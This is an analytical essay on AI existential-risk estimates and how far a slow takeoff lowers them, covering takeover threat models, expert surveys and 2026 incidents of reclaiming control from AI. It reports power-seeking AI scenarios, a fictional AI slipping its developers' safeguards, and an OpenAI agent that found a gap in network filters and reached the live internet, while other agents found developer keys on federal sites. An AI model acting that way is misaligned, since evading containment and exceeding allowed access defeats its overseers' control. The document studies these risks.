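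Institutions that adopt technology slowly may respond to danger slowly too. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the mid-twentieth century, despite the obvious disadvantages of failing to modernise it. If companies automated within ten years and regulators needed fifteen to catch up, slow government would add to the danger.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

*Why They Disagree* concludes that LeCun and Yampolskiy differ mainly over forecasts and causes, such as how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. Evidence can help with such disagreements, but total adoption in the early years is a weak test because both views allow for a gradual start.

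Narayanan and Kapoor make two predictions that are easier to test. They expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A clear and lasting AI lead at either task would weaken their claim that people with good tools can keep up.

Two comparisons would be more informative about the onset discount. One is between how many months a dangerous capability takes to become widely available and how long hospitals and power grids take to prepare for it. The other is between how long important organisations could keep working without AI today and how long they could do so in later years. If a bank could manage for a month today but only for an hour in 2030, it would have lost most of its ability to stop relying on AI, however slowly its use had grown.

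## Risk estimates built step by step

Narayanan and Kapoor reject numerical estimates of AI risk, but others often publish them, many as a single number. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 99.99% from Yampolskiy. Some people who give such numbers mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Hinton, whose own figure is 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is making a wild guess.

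When a risk estimate lists its steps, a reader can change one and leave the others alone, even if every step is partly a guess. A single number can't show how much of the risk depends on speed.

### Ord's 1 in 10

In 2020 Ord estimated a 1 in 10 chance that AI not aligned with human values would cause an existential catastrophe within a century, compared with 1 in 1,000 for climate change. He started from what he took to be the overall view of experts, that there was about a 1 in 2 chance of people developing AI agents better than humans at almost every task in that time. If all the risk comes from such agents, these estimates imply about a 1 in 5 chance that developing them would lead to catastrophe. Ord meant his figures to show only the right order of magnitude, according to a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*.

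Ord's 1 in 10 estimate doesn't separate fast takeoffs from slow ones. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he said that his book had focused on Yudkowsky and Bostrom's scenario, which he no longer thought applied directly because language models are not inherently agents. They also learn from human writing, so he thought their abilities might rise quickly to about the human level and then level off. But in September 2026, Sam Altman told Axios that models were becoming superhuman in many capabilities, so a plateau looks less likely.

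Ord kept his estimate at 1 in 10. He thought that racing between large technology companies had increased the danger and that growing government interest had reduced it, which left the overall picture "mixed". If his estimate had depended almost entirely on an intelligence explosion, his doubts about rapid progress beyond the human level should have lowered it a lot. But he usually rounds to the nearest factor of ten, so a smaller reduction might not show.

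The talk also gives a reason to doubt that people would use extra time well. Ord had expected a clear danger to unite humanity. People did unite at first during the COVID-19 pandemic, but within months the response split along national and political lines. Afterwards, Britain and the United States spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. If unity lasts only a few months, a danger that takes ten years to develop could easily outlast it.

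### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives a much more detailed estimate of the risk from AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Carlsmith divides the path from such systems to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

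| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look worth using | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
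| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that don't fit the premises. The total ranges from about 1% to 40% when he tries low and high values for the premises, and he says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. A shorter version of the argument, with only three premises, also gives about 5%.

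In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but did not change his figures for the six premises. AI progress alone can raise an estimate this much. A reader who considers the first two premises settled gets 9.9% by multiplying the figures for the other four, without changing any view about takeoff speed.

### Where slow onset lowers Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith doesn't assume a fast takeoff or an intelligence explosion. He thinks that either could make a difference, but that serious risk can arise without them.

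Speed matters most for the fifth premise. A trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and Carlsmith doesn't think failures on that scale would necessarily grow until everyone was disempowered, especially in a slower takeoff. People could recall products, pass laws or ban some systems. After several nuclear accidents, countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power, and people have so far refrained from cloning humans.

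The onset discount can therefore go mainly on the fifth premise.

| Discount on the fifth premise | Fifth premise | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 5.1% |
| One half | 20% | 2.6% |
| One tenth | 4% | 0.5% |

If Carlsmith's later estimate were exactly 10%, the same discounts would leave 5% and 1%.

The fourth premise also depends partly on speed, because Carlsmith expects people to see smaller failures before any that cost a trillion dollars. If slow onset halved the probability of the fourth premise as well as the fifth, the total would be 1.3%. Extra years could also let researchers make safe systems easier to build, which would lower the probability of the third.

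But Carlsmith's 40% already includes some discount, since it covers slow takeoffs as well as fast ones. Suppose he gave a fast takeoff a 25% chance, and thought failures would grow into disempowerment 70% of the time in a fast takeoff and 30% of the time in a slow one. The average would be:

0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.4

Ruling out a fast takeoff would then lower the probability of the fifth premise only to 30%, and the total to 3.9%. This split is invented, but anyone who discounts the whole 40% because takeoff is slow risks counting the same benefit twice.

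Carlsmith also gives reasons not to rely on what he calls "warning shots", early failures that people manage to contain. He shares the worries that training could merely hide bad behaviour and that competition could push developers to go ahead despite the warnings. He finds the slow response to climate change sobering.

Dividing the fifth premise's probability by ten would mean that people stopped 24 out of 25 trillion-dollar failures from becoming permanent disempowerment, which seems optimistic given the record on emissions. Halving the probability, so that people stop four out of five, is easier to defend. If people's ability to respond shrank over time, as in the first section's example where the response failed 80% of the time, the probability would double and the total risk would be about 10%.

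### Many competing AI systems

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who reviewed the report for Carlsmith's employer, the foundation Open Philanthropy, thought the argument depended more on speed than Carlsmith allowed. In *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), he argues that AI catastrophe requires either an AI suddenly becoming far more capable than everything around it or many AI systems deceiving people in the same way for years. Otherwise, he expects other AI systems and human institutions to keep a misaligned AI in check, much as competition restrains powerful countries and companies.

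He also considers society too cautious about new technology, if anything. In 2020 no country tested COVID-19 vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers, although he thinks doing so could have made vaccines available at least six months sooner. Carlsmith replies that caution helps somewhat, but that scientists have also continued risky research, such as making pathogens more dangerous to study them.

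Carlsmith's main reply is that competition between AI systems protects people only if people can still compete. He imagines many powerful systems, each trying to maximise the clicks on a different website. They might hold one another in check while humans lost all their influence. Similarly, no single human rules the world, but chimpanzees still have little say in what happens to them. The systems wouldn't have to conspire. If nobody knew how to align advanced AI, everyone who built it would build a misaligned version.

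He takes some comfort from a slower takeoff with many AI systems, because people could bargain with systems that were not yet extremely powerful. But he expects most ways of restraining misaligned AI to be temporary unless researchers also solve the alignment problem. A slow takeoff should lower the risk estimate a lot if Aschenbrenner is right that competition would keep working as a restraint, and less if competition only delays the loss of control. Vaid's experiments, in which cheating spread from agent to agent, make related failures more plausible than they were in 2021, but they don't show that AI systems could keep up a shared deception for years.

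### Christiano's figures for different outcomes

In 2023 Christiano published separate guesses for several outcomes that people often group together as "doom". The guesses mostly cover the ten years after people build AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He expects a slow takeoff by his own definition, so his figures show how high an estimate can be without assuming a sudden jump in capabilities.

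| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| No takeover, but most people die for another reason, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

Christiano's 22% estimate for AI takeover combines a 15% chance that AI systems built by people take over and a 7% chance that they don't, but later build smarter systems that do. He thinks most people die in half of the takeovers, which gives 11%. Adding the 9% chance that most people die from other causes gives a total of 20%.

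He warns that his numbers change from day to day, so a probability he puts at 50% one day might be 33% or 66% on another. Only the 15% estimate has much to do with his own research.

Christiano puts the chance that AI built by people will take over at 15%. When a reader asked what the chance would be if nobody tried to prevent a takeover, he said about 50%, so he expects prevention to remove about 70% of the risk. He notes that "no effort" is hard to define, and companies would presumably make some effort in a fast takeoff too. Still, anyone who lowers the 15% further because there will be time to respond would be counting much of that response twice.

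More than half of the 46% comes from outcomes other than an AI takeover. Christiano expects the world to be changing so quickly by then that a great deal could go wrong within ten years, so a takeoff that is slow by his definition can still lead into a decade of very rapid change. He considers the world reasonably robust against extinction, but less so against a takeover or a permanent dystopia, because nothing reliably corrects society's direction.

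### Whether Yudkowsky and Soares need a fast takeoff

The main claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*). The total risk therefore also depends on whether people build one.

Soares estimated the risk in his 2021 review of Carlsmith's report. He gave an 85% chance that people could build the relevant systems by 2070, a 95% chance that safe systems would then be much harder to build than unsafe ones, and a 95% chance that catastrophe would follow. The product is about 77%, and he put the total risk slightly higher. He expected governments and companies to respond badly to warning shots, and thought few failures would be both large enough to alarm people and small enough to correct. On this view,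 slow onset reduces the risk very little.

Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the magazine *Asterisk*, argues that the book's certainty depends on a fast takeoff, an assumption the book barely defends. Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity gets only one real attempt at aligning a superintelligence. Collier thinks this would make failure nearly certain only if earlier AI systems were too different for researchers to learn anything useful from them. If AI improves continuously, she argues, researchers can learn from their mistakes along the way. Yudkowsky told her that he doesn't believe his arguments depend on a fast takeoff.

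Max Harms defends Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). The book tells a story about an AI called Sable, which can't improve itself much and becomes a vast superintelligence only after humanity has lost power. Harms says they wrote it this way to show that their argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion. He compares humanity's single attempt at aligning a superintelligence with deflecting an asteroid. People already have spacecraft and relevant experience, but if the deflection fails, everyone still dies. Harms agrees that going slowly would help, since researchers could learn from weaker systems, as long as early success didn't make them overconfident.

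In her answer, Collier accepts that she was wrong to call the classic intelligence explosion essential to the book. She still thinks Yudkowsky and Soares need some radical break between earlier AI and the first dangerous system, because they claim that everyone will certainly die. She would agree with the weaker claim that building a superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone.

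She also doubts that there is one level of intelligence at which an AI becomes able to take over the world. An AI could be far better than human experts and still need slow laboratory experiments to make a biological weapon. In the meantime, people and other AI systems could respond.

Sable's escape is part of the dispute. Its developers let it think for sixteen hours overnight, and it finds a way around their safeguards. Collier sees this as a sudden break with earlier AI. Another participant in the discussion replied that the book's earlier models had already had similar thoughts but weren't capable enough to act on them.

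There could be only one real attempt and still be years of practice before it. Suppose the attempt would fail 95% of the time without practice on weaker systems, but only 40% of the time after a slow takeoff in which researchers learned a lot. Practice would then cut the risk by more than half, even with only one attempt. The risk would stay near 95% only if practice were almost worthless. A sudden jump in capabilities could make it almost worthless, but so could an AI that behaved well until it was strong enough to win. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore argue that the danger is serious without assuming a fast takeoff. To show that catastrophe is nearly certain, they would need much stronger evidence that practice won't help, and Collier is right that their book doesn't provide it.

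### From takeover to extinction

Most of these estimates include futures in which people lose power but survive. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written by Ryan Greenblatt in autumn 2025, estimates how many people would die if misaligned AI took over. Greenblatt puts the chance of human extinction in that case at around 25%, and the average death toll at about half of all people.

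He thinks extinction would most likely be a by-product of industrial growth, for example if AI systems built so many factories and power plants that the oceans boiled. He gives this a 15% chance. Takeover strategies that kill everyone and AI systems whose goals include killing people each add about 4 or 5 percentage points.

Greenblatt's main reason for expecting some people to survive is that keeping them alive would take very little. It would probably delay industrial growth by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AI systems would eventually control. Even a very slight motive to preserve humans could be enough, and Greenblatt gives about an 85% chance that AI would have one. A reader who commented on the post put the chance at no more than 10–15%, which would make extinction the usual result. John Clark Levin (2026) also questions Greenblatt's middle figures.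 He expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, partly because people would fight back as industry expanded.

If Greenblatt is right, Carlsmith's 5.1% implies only about a 1.3% chance of extinction, and Christiano's 22% chance of a takeover implies about 5.5%. Comparing a disempowerment estimate for AI with an extinction estimate for climate change would then overstate AI's relative risk of extinction about fourfold.

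The 25% may not apply to every slow scenario. Greenblatt defines a takeover as AI systems seizing effectively all power, excluding power they gain by trading with people and mostly honoring the deals. The automated companies in Critch's production web gain much of their power through trade.

A slower takeoff could also make a takeover deadlier. Greenblatt expects less powerful AI to kill a larger share of people because it would have more difficulty securing control without doing so. AI systems in an industrial race might also fall behind if they spared resources for humans. If slow onset halved the chance of a takeover but doubled the chance that a takeover killed everyone, the risk of extinction would stay the same.

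## Surveys, and what is left without fast takeoff

Few published estimates show how much of the risk from AI depends on a fast takeoff. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers, most of them at leading research organisations, to divide the risk by scenario, and 75 replied (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). The respondents assumed that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred and estimated how likely each of five scenarios was to have caused it, with "other scenarios" as a further option.

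In the scenario called "Superintelligence", a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world. Two more scenarios come from Christiano's 2019 essay, one about AI that pursues easily measured targets and one about influence-seeking systems that eventually fail catastrophically. The fourth is a war between people that becomes an existential catastrophe only because of developments in AI, and the fifth is deliberate misuse of AI.

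On average, the respondents gave each of the five scenarios a probability of 15% to 18%, and "other scenarios" 25%. So even people who worked on AI risk expected only about a sixth of AI catastrophes to come from the sudden takeover that Bostrom and Yudkowsky made famous.

The medians were lower, at 10–12.5% for the five scenarios and 20% for the rest, and they add up to well under 100%. This happens when people favour different scenarios. If three people each put 80% on a different scenario and 10% on each of the other two, the median for every scenario is 10% but the mean is 33%. The means are therefore better for dividing up a total.

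The respondents also disagreed more than the averages suggest. The middle half of the answers for "Superintelligence" ran from 5% to 20%, and for every scenario at least one person gave 70% or more. Respondents had little confidence in their own answers, giving a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (as certain as the odds for a fair die).

Most respondents (69%) had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since they started working in the field. Clarke and colleagues warn that this needn't mean the respondents found a fast takeoff less plausible, since they may have come to think something else would go wrong first.

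### Limits of the 2020 survey

Only one of the five scenarios specifies a quick rise in AI capabilities, but the others aren't all slow. A war can destroy a great deal in a day, and Christiano's influence-seeking systems build up gradually and then take control suddenly. Nobody can tell how fast the "other" catastrophes would be, since most of those respondents described had no public write-up. Kulveit and colleagues' paper on gradual disempowerment and Kasirzadeh's on accumulating harms both came later, and respondents might now assign some of the 25% to the scenarios in those papers.

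The definition of catastrophe was also broader than most readers would expect. It covered any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. That would include a nuclear war in 2050 that a safe and powerful AI, built in time, would have prevented. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to count such cases.

The shares also depend on who answered. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post summarising the unpublished full results, reports that people in policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, while people in technical work worried more about AI that pursues the wrong goals. The difference was only about 10% versus 15%, but the five averages are so close that a different mix of professions could change their order.

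### Totals from larger groups

According to Astral Codex Ten, the same respondents gave a median of about 10% for the total risk of an AI catastrophe, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%. Their median was about 25% if there were no directed effort to prevent such a catastrophe. They evidently expected the effort to remove more than half of the risk, so the 10% estimate already includes the effect of a substantial response.

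In 2023 the research project AI Impacts surveyed a much broader group. It wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 answered. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the version of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

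AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2026) presents the next round of the survey, from December 2024. Globaia's *How It Could Go*, an online collection of charts about possible AI futures, gives the median risk in that round as 10% and describes it as twice the 2023 figure. The median answer to one version of the 2023 question was already 10%, so researchers' views may have changed less than a doubling suggests.

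Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the way the 2023 survey framed its question about extinction. Many also suspect that worried people are more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This convincingly answers the worry about who replied, but it doesn't show that AI researchers are good forecasters, and AI Impacts itself sees little reason to think the numbers are highly reliable.

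Many AI researchers would apparently support a response. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. However, most of these researchers cannot stop it, and their support is not an estimate of the risk.

People who work on existential risk give higher figures. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in the field gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers from 5% to 95%. The survey question didn't limit the cause to AI. The sample also leans towards high estimates, because people who think the danger is small rarely choose to work on it.

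The lowest figures come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the tournament's AI experts gave 3%.

| Group | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 safety and governance researchers, 2020 | AI-related existential catastrophe | None | About 10% |
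| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None, or 100 years | 5% or 10% |
| 1,580 AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or a similarly bad outcome | None | 10% |
| 59 people working on existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |

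The deadline matters more for slow catastrophes than for fast ones. Suppose people lose control for good in 2070 and die out in 2130. A forecaster who gave a low chance of extinction by 2100 would look right at the deadline, even though control was already lost. If people lost control but survived, the forecaster would never look wrong. The tournament's question therefore leaves out much of the danger in gradual scenarios.

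Globaia converts the tournament's figures into yearly risks, so that readers can compare them with safety standards for other technologies. If P is the chance of disaster over 75 years and p is the chance in any one year, then:

1 − P = (1 − p)^75

By this formula, 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year and 3% is about 1 in 2,500. Globaia gives a limit of 1 in 10,000 for a single existing dam. The formula assumes the same risk every year, which suits a dam better than a gradual loss of control. In the slow scenarios, the annual chance of extinction could stay near zero for decades while people lost the ability to prevent it later.

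### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts about catastrophe under different speeds of AI progress. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) counts an AI-related event as a catastrophe if it kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. In the "slow" scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then. The table shows the experts' median forecasts.

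| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Slow progress cuts the risk over the century to a fifth. Optimists and pessimists agreed in their written reasons that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. The panel therefore broadly accepts the argument from speed of onset.

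But one fifth doesn't measure the onset discount alone, because the scenarios differ in how capable AI is in 2030 as well as in how quickly it got there. Some of the reduction probably comes from having weaker AI for longer. The slow scenario also allows a fast takeoff later, for example in 2045.

The definition of catastrophe also excludes many slow disasters. If AI-related harms killed a fifth of humanity at a steady rate over thirty years, fewer than 4% of people would die of them in any five-year period. The death toll could stay below the threshold in every such period, even though far more people would die in total than in some disasters that count. A loss of influence that killed nobody would not count either.

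Another of the panel's questions is closer to gradual disempowerment. The median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Experts who gave higher numbers argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

Most of the forecasters expect a smaller disaster first. The median expert gives a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gives 70%. If such an event happens, both groups think there is an even chance that it comes by 2035. Some forecasters expected such warnings to lead to protective rules before anything killed 10% of humanity. That expectation is reasonable for dangers that cause accidents early on, but weaker for accumulating harms, because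 a society may absorb them without a major accident until it is close to collapse.

### Subtracting the fast scenario

The simplest way to remove fast takeoff from an estimate is to use the shares from the 2020 survey. If the total risk is 10% and the "Superintelligence" scenario accounts for 15–18% of it, removing that scenario lowers the total by 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points, to between 8.2% and 8.5%.

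Christiano's scenario about measurable targets, the most purely gradual of the five, accounts for about the same amount of risk. Counting only that scenario, and excluding war, misuse and everything else, still leaves a risk of 1.5% to 1.8%.

An average share can mislead if the people who are most worried also expect the fastest takeoff. Suppose one researcher puts the total risk at 40% and attributes half of it to the fast scenario, while another puts it at 2% and attributes a twentieth of it to the fast scenario. Multiplying their average total (21%) by their average share (27.5%) gives a fast-scenario risk of 5.8%. But their individual estimates of that risk are 20% and 0.1%, which average about 10%. The published results don't show whether the survey had this problem.

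An individual's answer can also be very different from the average. Someone with a total of 10% who put 70% of it on "Superintelligence" would have only 3% left.

### Removing a scenario and assuming a slow takeoff

Subtracting the sudden-takeover scenario treats the futures that would have ended that way as safe. If takeoff is slow, AI still arrives in those futures and brings the risks of a slow takeoff, so the subtraction is not the same as assuming that takeoff will be slow.

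If 1,000 possible futures were split evenly between fast and slow takeoff, and 91 of the fast ones and 9 of the slow ones ended in catastrophe, the total risk would be 10%. Removing the catastrophes that follow a fast takeoff leaves 9 in 1,000, or 0.9%. But someone who learned that takeoff would be slow could rule out all 500 fast futures. The risk would then be 9 in 500, or 1.8%, which is twice as high.

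A second difference works in the opposite direction. "Superintelligence" is only one of the ways a fast takeoff could end badly. A country that saw a rival's AI pulling ahead within weeks might start a war, or a small group might use a sudden advantage to seize power. In the survey, these would fall under war and misuse. Learning that takeoff will be slow could therefore lower the estimates for several scenarios, and subtracting only "Superintelligence" would miss the reductions in the others.

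### A formula for the remaining risk

To condition on a slow takeoff, it helps to write the total as an average over fast and slow takeoffs:

total = s × fast risk + (1 − s) × slow risk

Here s is the chance of a fast takeoff. If the slow risk equals the fast risk multiplied by an onset discount d, the equation can be solved for the slow risk:

slow risk = d × total / (s + (1 − s) × d)

If the total risk is 10%, the chance of a fast takeoff is 50% and the onset discount is one tenth, the slow risk is 0.1 × 10% / 0.55, or about 1.8%, and the fast risk is about 18%. Multiplying the whole 10% by one tenth would give only 1%, and would repeat the double counting that could have affected the discount on Carlsmith's fifth premise.

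The next table shows how much of a 10% total is left if takeoff is slow. The values of s and the discounts are illustrative, and nobody has measured either.

| Chance of fast takeoff (s) | Discount of one half | One fifth | One tenth | One hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| 25% | 8.0% | 5.0% | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 5.3% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

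If an estimator thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely, more of their risk estimate is left after the fast-takeoff risk is removed. Someone who gives a 10% risk while expecting a slow takeoff has mostly estimated the slow risk already, so there is little to remove. So s has to be the estimator's own probability of a fast takeoff. A sceptic who thinks a fast takeoff is very unlikely can't apply their own s to a total from someone who was nearly sure of one.

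Some combinations require extreme beliefs. In the top row, a discount of one tenth implies a 53% chance that a fast takeoff would end in catastrophe, and a discount of one hundredth implies 92%. With a total of 25%, the February 2026 median, an s of 10% and a discount of one tenth would put that chance above 100%. Anyone who accepts that total and that s needs a discount no stronger than about one sixth.

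The 2020 survey provides another check. If s is one half and the discount is one tenth, fast takeoffs account for 91% of the total risk, but the respondents gave "Superintelligence" only 15–18%. These figures are compatible if most of the wars, misuse and other disasters would also follow a fast takeoff. If "Superintelligence" were the only way for a fast takeoff to go wrong, an s of one half would make a slow takeoff about five times as dangerous as a fast one. A discount of one tenth would then fit the survey answers only if the respondents gave a fast takeoff about a 2% chance, and the slow risk would be around 8.5%.

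So the survey can't show how large the discount should be, but people who want a large one have to explain why specialists spread so much of the risk over scenarios that don't mention a sudden jump in capabilities.

The expert panel offers rough values for both inputs. Its forecasts for slow and rapid progress suggest a discount of about one fifth. According to *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the panel's early results, the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress 28%. One reader of that post argues that the institute misreported the answers to this question. Rapid progress by 2030 also differs from a takeoff that lasts less than a year, so 23% is at best a loose guide to s. With these two values, a total risk of 10% falls to 5.2%, about half, if takeoff is slow.

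That result is higher than the panel's own 2% for slow progress because the panel's 10% applied only to rapid progress, and its average over all speeds would be lower than 10%. The formula is also exact only for one person's beliefs or a group's averages, and most surveys publish medians, so the decimals in the table aren't reliable.

### Comparing the remainder with climate change

The natural comparison is Ord's 0.1% for climate change, which is low largely because the Earth would stay habitable. If a fast takeoff has an even chance of happening, and the risk from AI without one is a tenth of the risk with one, then a 10% total risk from AI implies a 1.8% risk without a fast takeoff. That is eighteen times Ord's climate figure. On the same assumptions, the superforecasters' 0.38% total implies 0.07%, slightly below Ord's figure.

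If s is one half, a 10% estimate falls to 0.1% only with a discount of about one two-hundredth, while a discount of about one seventh is enough for the superforecasters' estimate. Whether slowness could bring the risk from AI down to the level of climate change therefore depends mostly on the initial estimate.

The last column of the table uses one hundredth, which was also the rough onset discount for the indirect risk from climate change. For anyone who starts from 10%, the AI risk would still be between 0.1% and 0.9% if people responded as well to a slow AI danger as that discount assumes they do to warming. The earlier scenarios give reasons to expect them to do worse, since AI could weaken the institutions that would have to respond.

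Comparing 0.07% with 0.1% is less informative, because the two figures come from different people. The superforecasters put the risk from AI at 0.38%, compared with Ord's 10%, and they may also put the risk from climate change much lower than he does. If the right figure for climate change were Halstead's best guess for the indirect risk, about 1 in 100,000, then 0.07% would be about seventy times as high.

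The figures also cover different outcomes. Ord's climate figure includes a permanent collapse that some people survive, while the superforecasters' figure covers only extinction. The AI researchers' 10% includes disempowerment and has no time limit. If a quarter of the catastrophes in the 1.8% ended in extinction, as Greenblatt estimates for AI takeovers, the chance of extinction would be about 0.45%. A fair comparison would then need an extinction-only figure for climate change too, and Halstead struggled to get the direct risk above 1 in 100,000.

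## Decisions to take control back from AI in 2026

According to the onset-speed argument, people will act once they see a slow harm. No slow AI catastrophe has run its course, but the events of 2026 are a small test of whether people take control back from an AI system when something goes wrong. A state regulator, a federal department and an AI company each did so. Other warnings have so far led to proposals and voluntary arrangements.

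### California's freeway ban

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had trouble with roadworks before California banned its cars from freeways. In May it paused freeway rides after several cars drove into closed sections. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The cars were back on freeways by late July, as Holt reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

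On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Its order called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" (quoted in ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). The ban became public on 17 November. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority.

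The ban was still in force at the end of November. Waymo has recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) counts 11 entries into closed lanes and reports that the company has no final fix. A second recall, issued the same day, concerns cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). The DMV wants evidence that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, and has set no date for their return.

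This partly fits the onset-speed argument. The regulator acted six days after the first November incident, before anyone was hurt, against a company that reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But the first response had failed, because the cars were making the same mistake about fourteen weeks after they returned. California could try again only because the earlier failures had done little damage.

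The ban also caused little disruption. Waymo still carries passengers on ordinary streets, and anyone who needs the freeway can drive or hire a human driver. The same order would be much harder to give in a city where most people had forgotten how to drive.

### Two models withdrawn for nineteen days

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The News International's *US lifts export ban on Anthropic's powerful Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) attributes this to national security concerns. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), and customers began to regain access on 1 July.

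The episode shows that one department can take a leading model off the market quickly. It is much weaker evidence that officials respond to visible harm, because nobody outside the government knows what prompted them to act. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reports that the restrictions followed a Pentagon decision to flag Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and that the government had still not told the company why. Without a stated reason, outsiders can't judge whether the withdrawal removed a danger or whether anything had changed before the models returned.

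### OpenAI's pause

On 20 September an OpenAI agent was training on a search task. OpenAI meant it to see only a stored copy of the web, but the agent found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. In its safety case, a written argument that the training was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it stopped the affected run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

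The wider pause became public within hours of OpenAI saying, on 25 September, that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that found developer keys for Department of Education data, and others that reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. The incidents did not appear to expose nonpublic information, but the public did not learn of them until the autumn.

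Training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes changes that have outlasted the eleven-day pause in training and probably matter more than the pause itself. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

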